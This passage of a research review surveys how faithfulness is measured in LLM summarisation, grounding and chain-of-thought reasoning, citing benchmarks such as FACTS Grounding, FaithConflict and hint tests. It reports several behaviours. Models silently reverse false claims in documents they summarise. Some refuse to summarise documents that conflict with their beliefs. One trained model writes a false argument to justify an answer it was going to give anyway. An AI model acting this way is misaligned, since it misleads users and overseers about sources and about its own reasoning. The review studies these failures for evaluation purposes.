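The automatic scores of the time also agreed much less with human ratings on highly abstractive summaries, the ones that most needed checking. On XSum, FEQA was the only score that correlated with the human ratings.

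### Comparing systems that copy equally

If copying raises faithfulness scores, a system that scores higher than its predecessor may simply copy more. Ladhak and colleagues found that models with higher coverage got higher average scores from an entailment model, from FactCC and from DAE, which checks whether the grammatical links between words in the summary follow from the source. They proposed judging a system by its effective faithfulness, which is how much more faithful it is than a plain system that copies just as much.

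To build the plain systems, they used Gigaword, a dataset for writing headlines from the first sentence of an article. They sorted its training examples into four groups by the coverage of the human headline, then trained a copy of the language model BART on each group, without doing anything to encourage faithfulness. Three people rated each model's headlines for 200 articles. From the most abstractive model to the most extractive, coverage was 50%, 61%, 74% and 87%, and faithfulness was 72%, 80%, 87% and 89%.

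Joining these four points with straight lines gives an estimate of the trade-off curve. The table compares each of the other systems with the curve at that system's coverage.

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training with DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
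| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |
| Selector tuned to be more cautious | 68.4% | 86.0% | 83.8% | +2.2 |

Loss truncation removes the training examples that the model predicts worst, and the DAE method trains only on words that DAE labels as supported. Both score at least 3 points higher than ordinary BART on faithfulness, but a plain model that copied as much would have scored slightly higher than either.

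The selector is Ladhak and colleagues' own method. Each of the four plain models writes a headline, and a version of FactCC retrained on the human ratings scores all four. The selector then picks the most abstractive headline that scores above a threshold. Its headlines copied far less than ordinary BART's and were about as faithful. With 200 articles, a faithfulness figure can have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the selector's margin over the curve is not decisive, though it also beat the curve on how-to articles from WikiHow.

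When Ladhak and colleagues chose among the four headlines using the human ratings instead of FactCC, faithfulness reached 98.0% at a coverage of only 63.6%. The faithfulness figure is inflated because they used the same ratings to pick the headlines and to score them. Still, the result suggests that one of the four models usually wrote a faithful headline without copying heavily, and that the hard part was recognising it.

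### Answers too vague to be wrong

A model can also avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark is meant to prevent this (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). It has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request for a summary, an answer or a rewritten version. One example asks for the main reasons that a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully supported by the document but useless, because it gives none of the reasons.

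The benchmark therefore uses language-model judges to check two things. They check whether the document supports every claim in a response, and a single unsupported claim fails it. They also check whether the response adequately addresses the request. A response that doesn't is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every claim in it.

In the original version, disqualification lowered the average scores of the nine models by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8 to 82.9 and lost first place to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6 to 83.6.

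The check was lenient. It disqualified a response only if all three judges agreed, and Jacovi and colleagues say they wanted to remove just the worst responses. In a test on 450 labelled responses, each judge seems to have missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones, and requiring all three to agree can only have increased the number missed.

The eligibility check blocks one easy way to get a high score, but a response made of relevant sentences pasted from the document can still pass both checks. Such a response may be fine if the user wants to find a fact, but not if they asked for a summary in plain language.

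### Current scores and their judges

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They published scores for 15 models in December 2025, including these:

| Model | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
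| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 |

Newer models have since replaced the leaders, but the scores show how much results depend on the judges. Cheng and colleagues tested their judges on 320 responses that people had rated. According to rates calculated from the published figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17% of the grounded responses and passed 51% of the ungrounded ones, while GPT-5 rejected 27% and passed 32%. This fits the review's finding that judges are worse at recognising unfaithful statements than faithful ones.

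With those error rates, a model whose responses were always grounded would score only about 78, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been close to the maximum. A model whose responses were never grounded would score about 42, which is higher than the scores of o3 and o4-mini. The error rates therefore probably vary by model, and some of the gaps in the table may come from how easily the judges can match a model's wording to the document. Judges may also favour their own output. In the original version, models rated their own responses about 3% higher than other models' responses, on average.

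### Whether reasoning models summarise more faithfully

On FACTS Grounding, models that reason at length before answering don't consistently score higher or lower than models that don't. The top model reasons at length, but so do o3 and o4-mini, which scored below GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model. In the benchmark's original version, the two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came last.

Other benchmarks give conflicting results. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, had models summarise more than 7,700 articles and scored the summaries with its own detection model. Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each exceeded 10%. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Vectara excludes refusals from this rate and reports them separately, so readers can see whether a model lowered its rate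 by declining difficult articles.

Vectara's researchers also developed FaithJudge, a language-model judge that is given examples of hallucinations marked by people (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). Reasoning models did well on its leaderboard. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.78% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15.85% for GPT-4o. The leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries, so it differs from Vectara's other benchmark in more than the scorer.

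The most direct comparison is *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025), which tested GPT-5, o1 and o3 against GPT-4.1 prompted in nine ways, using 100 documents from each of eight datasets. GPT-5 had the highest average faithfulness scores on both SummaC and AlignScore. But the reasoning models also copied more than GPT-4.1 did with most of the prompting methods, which may explain some of their advantage.

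When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high, AlignScore fell on all three datasets they tried. They suggest that the model was overthinking and filling gaps that the source left open. The model might also have reworded the source more, which could lower AlignScore without making the summaries less faithful.

On scientific papers, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget from 0 to 1,024 tokens lowered AlignScore from 0.878 to 0.747 but raised SummaC from 0.483 to 0.532. A developer choosing a setting would reach opposite conclusions depending on which scorer they used.

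### Whether the conflict is in the models or the scores

Among Yuan and Zhang's prompting methods, the more abstractive groups had lower SummaC scores, much like the models that Ladhak and colleagues tested in 2021. But SummaC is an entailment score, so we might see this pattern even if the summaries were equally faithful. Human ratings are better evidence, and Yuan and Zhang collected them for five systems.

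Human raters gave GPT-5 the highest score for faithfulness, 4.42 out of 5, and gave the lowest, 3.98, to a method that extracts important sentences and then writes a summary from them. A language-model judge rated all five methods between 4.96 and 4.99, with the extraction method slightly ahead of GPT-5. The extraction method also scored only 2.77 for completeness. Starting from the document's own sentences doesn't protect a summary if the selection leaves out what the reader needs to understand them. For example, the method's summary of instructions for cutting vegetables into thin sticks left out the final cut.

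Rewording can still introduce errors. Under the same instructions, pieces should be 2 to 3 inches long for cooking but could be longer if eaten raw. A method that summarised the document in chunks and combined the results applied the 2-to-3-inch rule to all pieces. A careful writer could have avoided this mistake without copying the sentence.

The evidence points to two causes. The first is that early models faced a real trade-off, because they weren't good at rewording and sometimes learned from unfaithful summaries. BERTSum's results and the choice among four headlines both suggest that better models and better selection can reduce it. The second cause is the automatic scoring, which a better summariser doesn't change. A copied sentence passes almost automatically, while a reworded one depends on the scorer to recognise its meaning.

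For current models, the automatic scores are probably the larger part of the problem. The evidence isn't conclusive because Yuan and Zhang, unlike Ladhak and colleagues, didn't compare human ratings of systems that copy equal amounts. If people rated today's abstractive summaries as faithful as extractive ones, any remaining gap in the automatic scores would come from the scorers.

Most documents can be summarised faithfully in new words. The exception is text whose exact wording matters. If a contract requires a company to use "reasonable endeavours", replacing the phrase with "try hard" may change what the company has to do. Even a highly capable summariser then has to quote the phrase or lose some of its meaning.

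## Reporting or correcting a source that is wrong

Suppose a research report concludes that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. The conclusion is false, and parents who follow it raise their baby's risk of sudden infant death. Two users paste in the report, and one asks, "What does this say?" while the other asks, "What is true?" The answer "on their stomachs" is correct for the first user but dangerous advice for the second. The second user should be told "on their backs," even though that misdescribes the report.

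As with the bridge leaflet, the right answer depends on the request. A benchmark that attaches the report to a question such as "In what position should babies sleep?" doesn't specify whether to report the source's claim or correct it, so its answer key will mark one of two reasonable answers wrong. Specifying this in the question removes the conflict. Allowing longer answers can remove it too, since "The report says stomachs, but doctors advise backs" would serve both users, but many question-answering tests accept only a short phrase.

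### Scoring the two requests separately

*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) tests five open models on the same questions and documents under two instructions. In strict mode, the model is told to answer strictly according to the document. In truth mode, it is warned that the document may be misleading and asked for the factually correct answer. On three benchmarks the documents are right, so the correct answer is the same in both modes. On the other three, each document supports a false answer, which counts as right in strict mode and wrong in truth mode.

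Without any document, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 92.8% of the questions in one of these sets, CounterFact. With the false documents, it gave the document's answer 100% of the time in strict mode. An evaluator checking those answers against the real facts would have scored it 0% for following its instructions. In truth mode, it gave the correct answer only 36.0% of the time, which is a real failure because it could usually answer correctly without a document and the prompt had instructed it to be sceptical.

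Jin and colleagues then tried to fix this with intent-guided decoding, which adjusts the probabilities of each next word:

$$p_{\text{final}} \propto p_{\text{user}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{doc}}}{p_{\text{mem}}}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

Here $p_{\text{user}}$ comes from the user's full prompt, $p_{\text{doc}}$ from a prompt that tells the model to follow the document, and $p_{\text{mem}}$ from prompts without the document. A positive $\lambda$ gives more weight to the document, and a negative one gives more weight to memory. The software sets $\lambda$ according to the mode and the model's confidence, and keeps it near 0 when document and memory agree. If the model strongly prefers the remembered answer, the software uses that answer directly.

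Suppose the user's prompt gives "stomach" a probability of 0.6 and "back" 0.4. The prompt that favours the report gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the prompts without the report give 0.1 and 0.9. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 raises the probability of "stomach" to 0.93, while a $\lambda$ of −0.5 lowers it to 0.14.

In truth mode, the method raised accuracy on false documents by 13.0 to 65.4 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark, and lowered accuracy on correct documents by 0.6 to 7.2 points. Qwen2.5-14B reached 89.4% on CounterFact in truth mode and stayed at 100% in strict mode, so the same model could do well on both requests. What the model knew still limited its accuracy. On ConflictBank, it got 61.2% right without documents and only 55.4% in truth mode.

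The experimenters specified which mode the software should use. When they removed the mode from the calculation of $\lambda$, Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy on false documents fell from 73.7% to 63.1% in truth mode and from 90.1% to 83.4% in strict mode. A user who just asks a question doesn't name a mode, so the software would have to infer it.

### Following a document and misreading it

Even when everyone agrees that the model should follow the document, pushing it to do so can cause other mistakes. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, studied models that answer from retrieved documents which contradict what the models learned in training. They describe two main kinds of error:

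- In an over-confidence error, the model sticks to its own knowledge and ignores the document.
- In an incorrect-match error, the model draws on the document but takes the wrong answer from it.

They compared an unmodified model with methods for making models follow documents, either by changing the prompt or by changing the word probabilities during decoding. The table gives the share of answers with each error on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

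| Method | MuSiQue: over-confidence | MuSiQue: incorrect match | SQuAD: over-confidence | SQuAD: incorrect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Prompting | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Decoding | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

On average, the methods reduced over-confidence errors by 6.4 points and increased incorrect-match errors by about 6.7, so the combined total barely changed. The paper's introduction swaps these two averages. With decoding, the combined total rose from 18.8% to 21.6% on MuSiQue and from 23.5% to 25.4% on SQuAD.

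Zhang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the increase in incorrect matches to the suppression of the model's own knowledge, which they think it needs to interpret the document. A simpler explanation is that the model was already poor at reading the document, but this didn't show when it answered from memory. That can't explain all of the increase. On MuSiQue, decoding removed 6.3 points of over-confidence errors but added 9.1 points of incorrect matches, so at least 2.8 points must come from questions on which the unmodified model hadn't been over-confident.

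Results from their own method suggest that this drawback is avoidable. The model first writes down the facts it identifies as relevant, and the software finds the passages closest to those facts. The model then compares these passages with the full document and answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 79.9% on MuSiQue and from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD. With Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue, an older prompting method scored slightly higher, at 78.7% compared with 78.0%.

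### False rules taught by example

A prompt can also mislead a model through worked examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads* (a separate paper from the one on intent-guided decoding), built a benchmark of 3,500 questions from 700 pseudoscientific theories. Each prompt contains several examples that consistently follow a false rule, then a question to which the false rule and the real one give different answers. The score, called the Reality Rate, is

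$$\frac{N_R}{N_R+N_C},$$

where $N_R$ counts answers that follow the real rule and $N_C$ counts answers that follow the false one. Answers that match neither drop out.

Across the Qwen3 base models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on a standard test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Li and colleagues call this inverse scaling, but the 3.5-point fall is small next to the 27.4-point gain. Each theory supplies five similar questions, so there are fewer than 3,500 independent cases. The firmer finding is that larger models became much better at picking up rules without becoming better at rejecting false ones. More capable models also struggled. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.1%, the highest of six, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.6%.

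Some of these answers may not be mistakes. The prompts include hints that the rule is, for example, somebody's personal theory, but no instruction to ignore it. People who supply several worked examples usually want the model to continue the pattern. Removing the examples raised the Qwen3 models' Reality Rate by an average of 29.8 points, while removing the statement of the theory raised it by only 7.5. The models may have treated the examples as an implicit instruction, in which case the benchmark partly measures how they interpret an unclear request.

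Training can make this tendency worse. Common methods for improving how models learn from examples lowered accuracy on the real answers by up to 15 points. Li and colleagues instead trained models on matched cases in which the text indicates whether the demonstrated rule applies. Across four models, this raised the standard score by an average of 5.8 points and accuracy on the real answers by 9.2. So the two abilities can improve together if the training data show when each is appropriate.

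### Documents that lack the answer

A document can also be true but leave out what the user needs. In strict mode the model should then say that it doesn't know, even if it remembers the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 3,344 questions, each paired with a passage that contains the answer and a nearly identical one that lacks the key information. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage and to write "I don't know" if the passage isn't sufficient.

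Over-answering is the share of insufficient passages on which the model answers anyway, and over-abstention is the share of sufficient passages on which it says it doesn't know. The results cover 39 models, counting a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately. By the published averages, 34 of them over-answer more than they over-abstain.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
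| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Twelve Qwen models appear both with and without reasoning. In ten of them, turning reasoning on raised over-answering and lowered over-abstention, and in the other two it did the opposite. Reasoning seems to have made most of these models more likely to answer, whether or not the passage justified an answer.

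Some over-answers are correct because the model remembered the fact. Zhang, Peng and colleagues call this internal knowledge leakage and count it as an error, which is fair given their instructions, but a user in truth mode would welcome the same answer.

They also trained four models with reinforcement learning. When the passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question, "I don't know" scored 1 and any answer scored −1. When it did, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. The training questions came from two sources, one with multi-hop questions, which combine several facts, and one with single-hop questions, which need only one. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with over-answering before the slash and over-abstention after it.

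| Training data | Multi-hop questions | Single-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.6% / 6.5% | 45.4% / 6.0% |
| Sufficient passages multi-hop, insufficient ones single-hop | 63.4% / 2.6% | 1.4% / 61.7% |
| Sufficient passages single-hop, insufficient ones multi-hop | 3.3% / 95.6% | 83.2% / 1.1% |
| Both passages for each question | 18.1% / 10.6% | 13.7% / 7.7% |

When all the sufficient passages came from one source, the model could earn its reward by recognising the source, without checking whether the passage contained the answer. It learned to answer one type of question and decline the other. Pairing removes this shortcut because the two passages for each question differ only in the key information. But the paired data also included sufficient and insufficient passages from both sources, so this comparison can't rule out that mixing the sources without pairing the questions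 would have been enough.

The balance of sufficient and insufficient passages in the training data also matters, and an even mix gave roughly the best results. Training only on sufficient passages made both Llama models answer every question whose passage was insufficient. No model trained only on insufficient passages could both answer correctly and abstain when appropriate.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues conclude that this training doesn't affect general abilities. Most of their scores support this conclusion, but after paired training Qwen3-4B fell from 34.9% to 31.0% on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark. The benchmark has about 12,000 questions, so the drop is too large to be due to chance. In all three models for which they varied the training mix, the version trained only to abstain scored lowest on MMLU-Pro. Perhaps some of these models had learned to abstain on ordinary questions too.

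Another subset contains passages with altered facts. Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning off, answered 88.4% of the questions correctly from the original passages but only 47.4% from the altered ones. It said "I don't know" only about 6 percentage points more often, so in most of the additional failures it gave an answer that the passage didn't support. Even under an explicit strict instruction, the model often failed to report a source that contradicted what it had learned in training.

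### The FaithGap

FaithConflict, the set of paired documents that Zahraei and colleagues used to follow models through training, measures this reluctance directly. Each of its 940 pairs has one document that agrees with what models believe and one that conflicts with it. The documents average 264 words and present their claims as the findings of large studies. A model summarises each document in one sentence, and another model judges the summary. The main score is

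$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}_{\text{agree}} - \text{FaithRate}_{\text{conflict}},$$

where FaithRate is the percentage of summaries that the judge labels faithful. Llama-3.1-70B summarised 95.7% of the agreeable documents faithfully and 69.6% of the conflicting ones, so its FaithGap is 26.1 points.

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints, including several training stages of the same models. Every gap was positive, from 3.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter model trained without safety data to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap averaged 30.7 points for claims relevant to safety, such as health misinformation and social prejudice, 16.8 for plain facts and maths, and about zero for contested opinions. Models apparently change a claim only when they assign a fairly high probability to its being false. Safety training can't be the only cause, because the gap also appears for maths,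 and safety training doesn't aim to protect users from mathematical errors.

In all five open families with two sizes, the larger finished model had the larger gap. In Llama-3.1, the gap rose from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion. But the training stages in two of these families show that size isn't the only factor.

| Model | After training on example answers | After preference optimisation | Final version |
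|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Before preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the larger Tulu-3 model had the smaller gap. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than either Tulu-3 model, and its gap of 15.8 was smaller than that of the finished 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3.

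Zahraei and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter models with and without safety data to find out whether it caused the increase. Leaving it out reduced the final gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on the safety claims but got slightly worse on facts and maths. The gap fell more, from 21.6 to 10.7 points, when they rebuilt the preference pairs so that a faithful summary of a conflicting document was the preferred answer.

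Asking for a chain of thought before the summary widened the FaithGap in 17 of the 22 checkpoints. Llama-3.1-70B's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet's barely changed, from 32.3 to 32.1, because its rate of faithful summaries fell by nearly the same amount for both kinds of document, from 99.0% to 42.4% for agreeable ones and from 66.7% to 10.3% for conflicting ones. The FaithGap is the difference between these two rates, so a model that fails equally often on both kinds gets a perfect score of zero. Reports of the FaithGap therefore need to include both rates.

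In 65.1% of its reasoning chains for conflicting documents, Claude argued that the document was untrustworthy and used this as grounds for not reporting it. The suspicion was reasonable, since the researchers had invented the studies, but it didn't fulfill the request for a summary.

### Is there a three-way conflict?

Zahraei and colleagues describe their results as a trilemma between capability, alignment and faithfulness, but one response can satisfy all three. For example, a model could write, "A study found that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs. [Warning: this contradicts medical advice and is dangerous.]" This reports the source and protects the reader, and only a model capable enough to recognise the error could add the warning. Under FaithConflict's criteria, a summary with a separate disclaimer is faithful. Safety and faithful reporting are therefore compatible for most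 of these documents, and the gap reflects what models have learned to do.

The score also combines very different failures. The table shows how three models responded to the conflicting documents on safety topics.

| Response | Tulu-3 70B after preference optimisation | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the claim without a disclaimer | 36.3% | 59.8% | 37.6% |
| Silently reverses the claim | 46.9% | 14.5% | 1.3% |
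| Refuses | 0.0% | 1.3% | 46.6% |
| Anything else, such as a hedge, correction or disclaimer | 16.8% | 24.4% | 14.5% |

Tulu-3 and Claude have nearly the same overall FaithGap, but Tulu-3 mostly misleads the reader, while Claude mostly declines. A reader who gets a refusal knows they have no summary and can read the document. If the summary silently reverses the report's advice instead, the reader believes that the report recommends putting babies to sleep on their backs. That might not harm a parent who only wants advice, but an editor checking leaflets for a maternity ward would approve the report and send it to hundreds of parents. Silent reversal therefore fails as a summary, and also as a safety measure wherever somebody will act on the document itself.

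If unclear instructions caused the gap, clearer ones should close it. Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to report only what the document states, without judging whether it is true. The share of faithful summaries of conflicting documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o and from 83.2% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 66.7% to 75.5% for Claude. The share fell for four of the 15 models tested. Gemma-3 12B had often reported a prejudiced claim and added a disclaimer. The new instruction ruled out disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on social claims fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

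Unclear requests therefore explain part of the gap in some models, but not all of it, because the gap persisted when the researchers asked models to copy a study's conclusion almost word for word. Claude's gap on that task was 45.4 points, the largest in the study. This looks like a training trade-off that better preference data can at least reduce. We can't tell from the size of the gap whether fixing it would always make models less safe or less capable, which would make this a harder conflict.

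### One judge and its instructions

A single model, Qwen-2.5 32B, judged the faithfulness of every summary. Five people checked 100 of its labels, and their majority agreed with the judge every time on whether a summary was faithful. With a sample of 100, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 3%. If the judge mislabelled 3% of both faithful and unfaithful summaries, regardless of the document, a true gap of 30 points would appear as 28.2. An error that depended on the document would matter more. If the judge wrongly failed an extra 3% of summaries only when the claim was false, it would add about 3 points to the gap, which could account for most of the smallest gap but only a small part of Claude's.

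The judge's instructions are a bigger concern than its accuracy, and the human check can't test them because the annotators used the same rules. A summary that begins "according to the document" counts as hedging, and therefore as unfaithful, if the document presents its claim as confirmed. Yet "According to the document, babies sleep most safely on their stomachs" is a good answer to "What does this say?" The difference between an acceptable disclaimer and an unacceptable correction is also small. A report of the claim passes if it is followed by a bracketed note that the claim is wrong, but fails if it is followed by a sentence starting with "However". Since the task allows only one sentence, models have little room for a disclaimer anyway.

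Hedging made up a minority of the failures on FaithConflict, about 6 of GPT-4o's 21 points, so a more lenient rule would leave most of its gap in place. The rule would matter far more for the 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation that Zahraei and colleagues also tested. Seven models gave unfaithful summaries of 37% to 46% of these posts, mostly by hedging. Silent reversals, the most alarming failure, almost disappeared, with 2 in 4,592 responses. They may depend on documents that state a falsehood as confidently as a large study would. The posts have no accurate versions for comparison, so it is unknown whether the models would have hedged just as often about true ones.

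### When refusing or correcting is better

There is a reasonable case for refusing to summarise some documents. A user can turn a summary into misinformation by copying it without the disclaimer, but can't do this with a refusal. Summaries also reach people who never see the original, for example when a search tool retrieves a document and shows only its main point. In FaithConflict, 282 of the 940 pairs concern social prejudice. If a model writes that a study confirmed a slur, it repeats the slur and presents a nonexistent study as real, and it is hard to see what the reader gains.

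This argument is weaker when the user supplied the document, because a refusal can't withhold a claim they already have. A refusal may also deny an accurate account to the people who most need one, such as a moderator deciding whether to remove a post or a doctor who wants to know what a patient has been reading. Zahraei and colleagues base the decision on what the user asks. They accept that a model should intervene when someone asks whether to drink bleach, but not when someone asks what a document claims.

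For most documents, the user's request seems to settle whether a model should report what the source says or correct it, but there are exceptions. If a document gives working instructions for a weapon, a faithful summary repeats them, and adding a warning doesn't make them less usable. Faithfulness and safety then require different outputs, and an open refusal is the better choice. If a document makes a false claim about how babies should sleep, the model can report the claim accurately and add a clear warning, which removes most of the danger.

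## Choosing and combining faithfulness measures

The judge's instructions affected the FaithGap, and they matter in hint tests too, where someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. A developer also has to choose among tests that measure different things and sometimes give conflicting results.

### The same reasoning, scored three ways

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took the 10,276 answers that hints had changed in 12 open-weight models and scored the reasoning behind them with three classifiers:

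- A keyword search looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- A pipeline ran the same search, then had three language models vote on the cases without a match. Its rate was 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. Its rate was 69.7%.

The 12.9-point gap between the pipeline and Claude understates their disagreement, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. They gave different labels to 27% of the cases. Both found an acknowledgement in 63%, and neither did in 10%.

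| Hint | Pipeline | Claude | Acknowledged only according to the pipeline | Acknowledged only according to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |
| Automatic grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| Answer key in a tag | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |

The table omits the keyword search because its published rates by hint average 81.9%, which doesn't match its overall rate of 74.4%.

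In a typical disagreement between the pipeline and Claude, a model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and writes that it also arrives at B. The pipeline classifies this reasoning as faithful because it mentions the professor, while Claude classifies it as unfaithful because the model presents its own analysis as the reason for its answer. Young considers both readings defensible and had no human labels to decide between them.

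The better reading depends on what the score is for. A mention is enough to warn a reader that the remark was there, but it doesn't explain why the model answered B, since the model had chosen another option without the remark and its "also" is probably untrue. Claude's standard is therefore closer to faithfulness, although Claude didn't always apply it strictly. For example, it accepted a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of the answer-key tag.

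The choice of classifier also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 with the pipeline (98.9%) and seventh with Claude (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). The two rankings correlate at 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90).

Accounting for how often a model follows hints doesn't solve this problem. With Claude's labels, Qwen3.5-27B and Seed-1.6-Flash both show unacknowledged influence in about 14% of attempts. With the pipeline's labels, Seed's rate is still 14%, but Qwen's is only 0.5%.

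Adding a second judge is cheap, since judging the whole dataset with Claude cost $48.99, or about half a cent per case. Young recommends publishing the range of results from at least two classifiers, along with their full instructions.

### Whether training for one measure improves the others

Two judges can agree about a test that measures the wrong thing. One way to compare tests is to train a model to do well on one and see whether it improves on the rest. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis submitted to the University of Copenhagen in July, includes the experiments by Sun and colleagues in which training on one proxy often failed to improve another. They worked like this:

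1. A model writes 40 chains of thought for each question.
2. The researchers score the chains with one measure and keep the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones.
3. They train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chains or to prefer them to the lowest-scoring ones.
4. They test the trained model on every measure.

Three of the measures (early answering, inserted mistakes and replacing the whole chain with dots) damage the reasoning and give a higher score when the probability of the original answer drops. A fourth rewords the start of the chain and gives a higher score when the model keeps its answer. The fifth makes the model forget one reasoning step at a time and counts how often its answer changes.

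Three models, two datasets and two training methods gave 12 runs for each measure. The table combines the datasets and gives the number of runs in which each score rose. The last row covers only 11 runs.

| Trained on | Early answering | Inserted mistake | Dots | Rewording | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Inserted mistake | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Dots | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
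| Rewording | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Forgetting | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 11 |

Rewording was the least stable measure. Its score improved in only 19 of 36 runs when the researchers trained on one of the three damage tests, about what chance would produce. The inserted-mistake score was also unstable, improving in 21 of 36 runs when they trained on one of the other three text-altering tests. The early-answering and dots scores each improved in 28 of 36. Most changes were small, averaging a few hundredths on scales that run from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1.

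Sun and colleagues suggest that the rewording test conflicts with the damage tests because it rewards answers that stay the same. A model that became more sensitive to any change in its text would score better on the damage tests and worse on the rewording test. They saw this pattern after merging two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on early answering and one on dots. The early-answering score rose from 0.12 in the original model to 0.38, while the rewording score moved from −0.022 to −0.040, further from its ideal value of 0.

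They recommend the forgetting measure as a training target because training on it improved the other scores most consistently. However, they left one run out of the measure's row in the table, in which training on forgetting lowered all four other scores. They kept the corresponding runs for the other measures. If we count the missing run, training on forgetting improved the four text-altering scores in 36 of 48 comparisons (75%), hardly better than the 26 of 36 (72%) for training on rewording. The forgetting measure also takes about 20 minutes per question on one processor, compared with 0.04 seconds for early answering, so scoring 500 questions would take about a week.

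The reasoning chains are another reason for caution. In one question about which wheel would stop a car fastest, the right answer is the one with dry brake pads. Before training, a model's reasoning favored dry pads, but it chose the option with wet pads. After training, it chose wet pads again, this time reasoning that water acts as a bonding agent. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning matches the answer, but the model may have only learned to write a false argument for an answer it was going to give anyway.

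A measure used in training can't also be the test, and the best replacement is one on which the likely shortcut would lower the score. For example, after training on inserted mistakes, a better early-answering score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that changes its answer whenever its reasoning is damaged would improve on both measures. Rewording the reasoning is a harder test for such a model to pass.

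### Explanations that mention everything

The counterfactual test, introduced by Pepa Atanasova and colleagues in 2023, also works on explanations a model writes after answering. Researchers insert a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the answer changes, the word must have influenced it, so they check whether the new explanation mentions the word.

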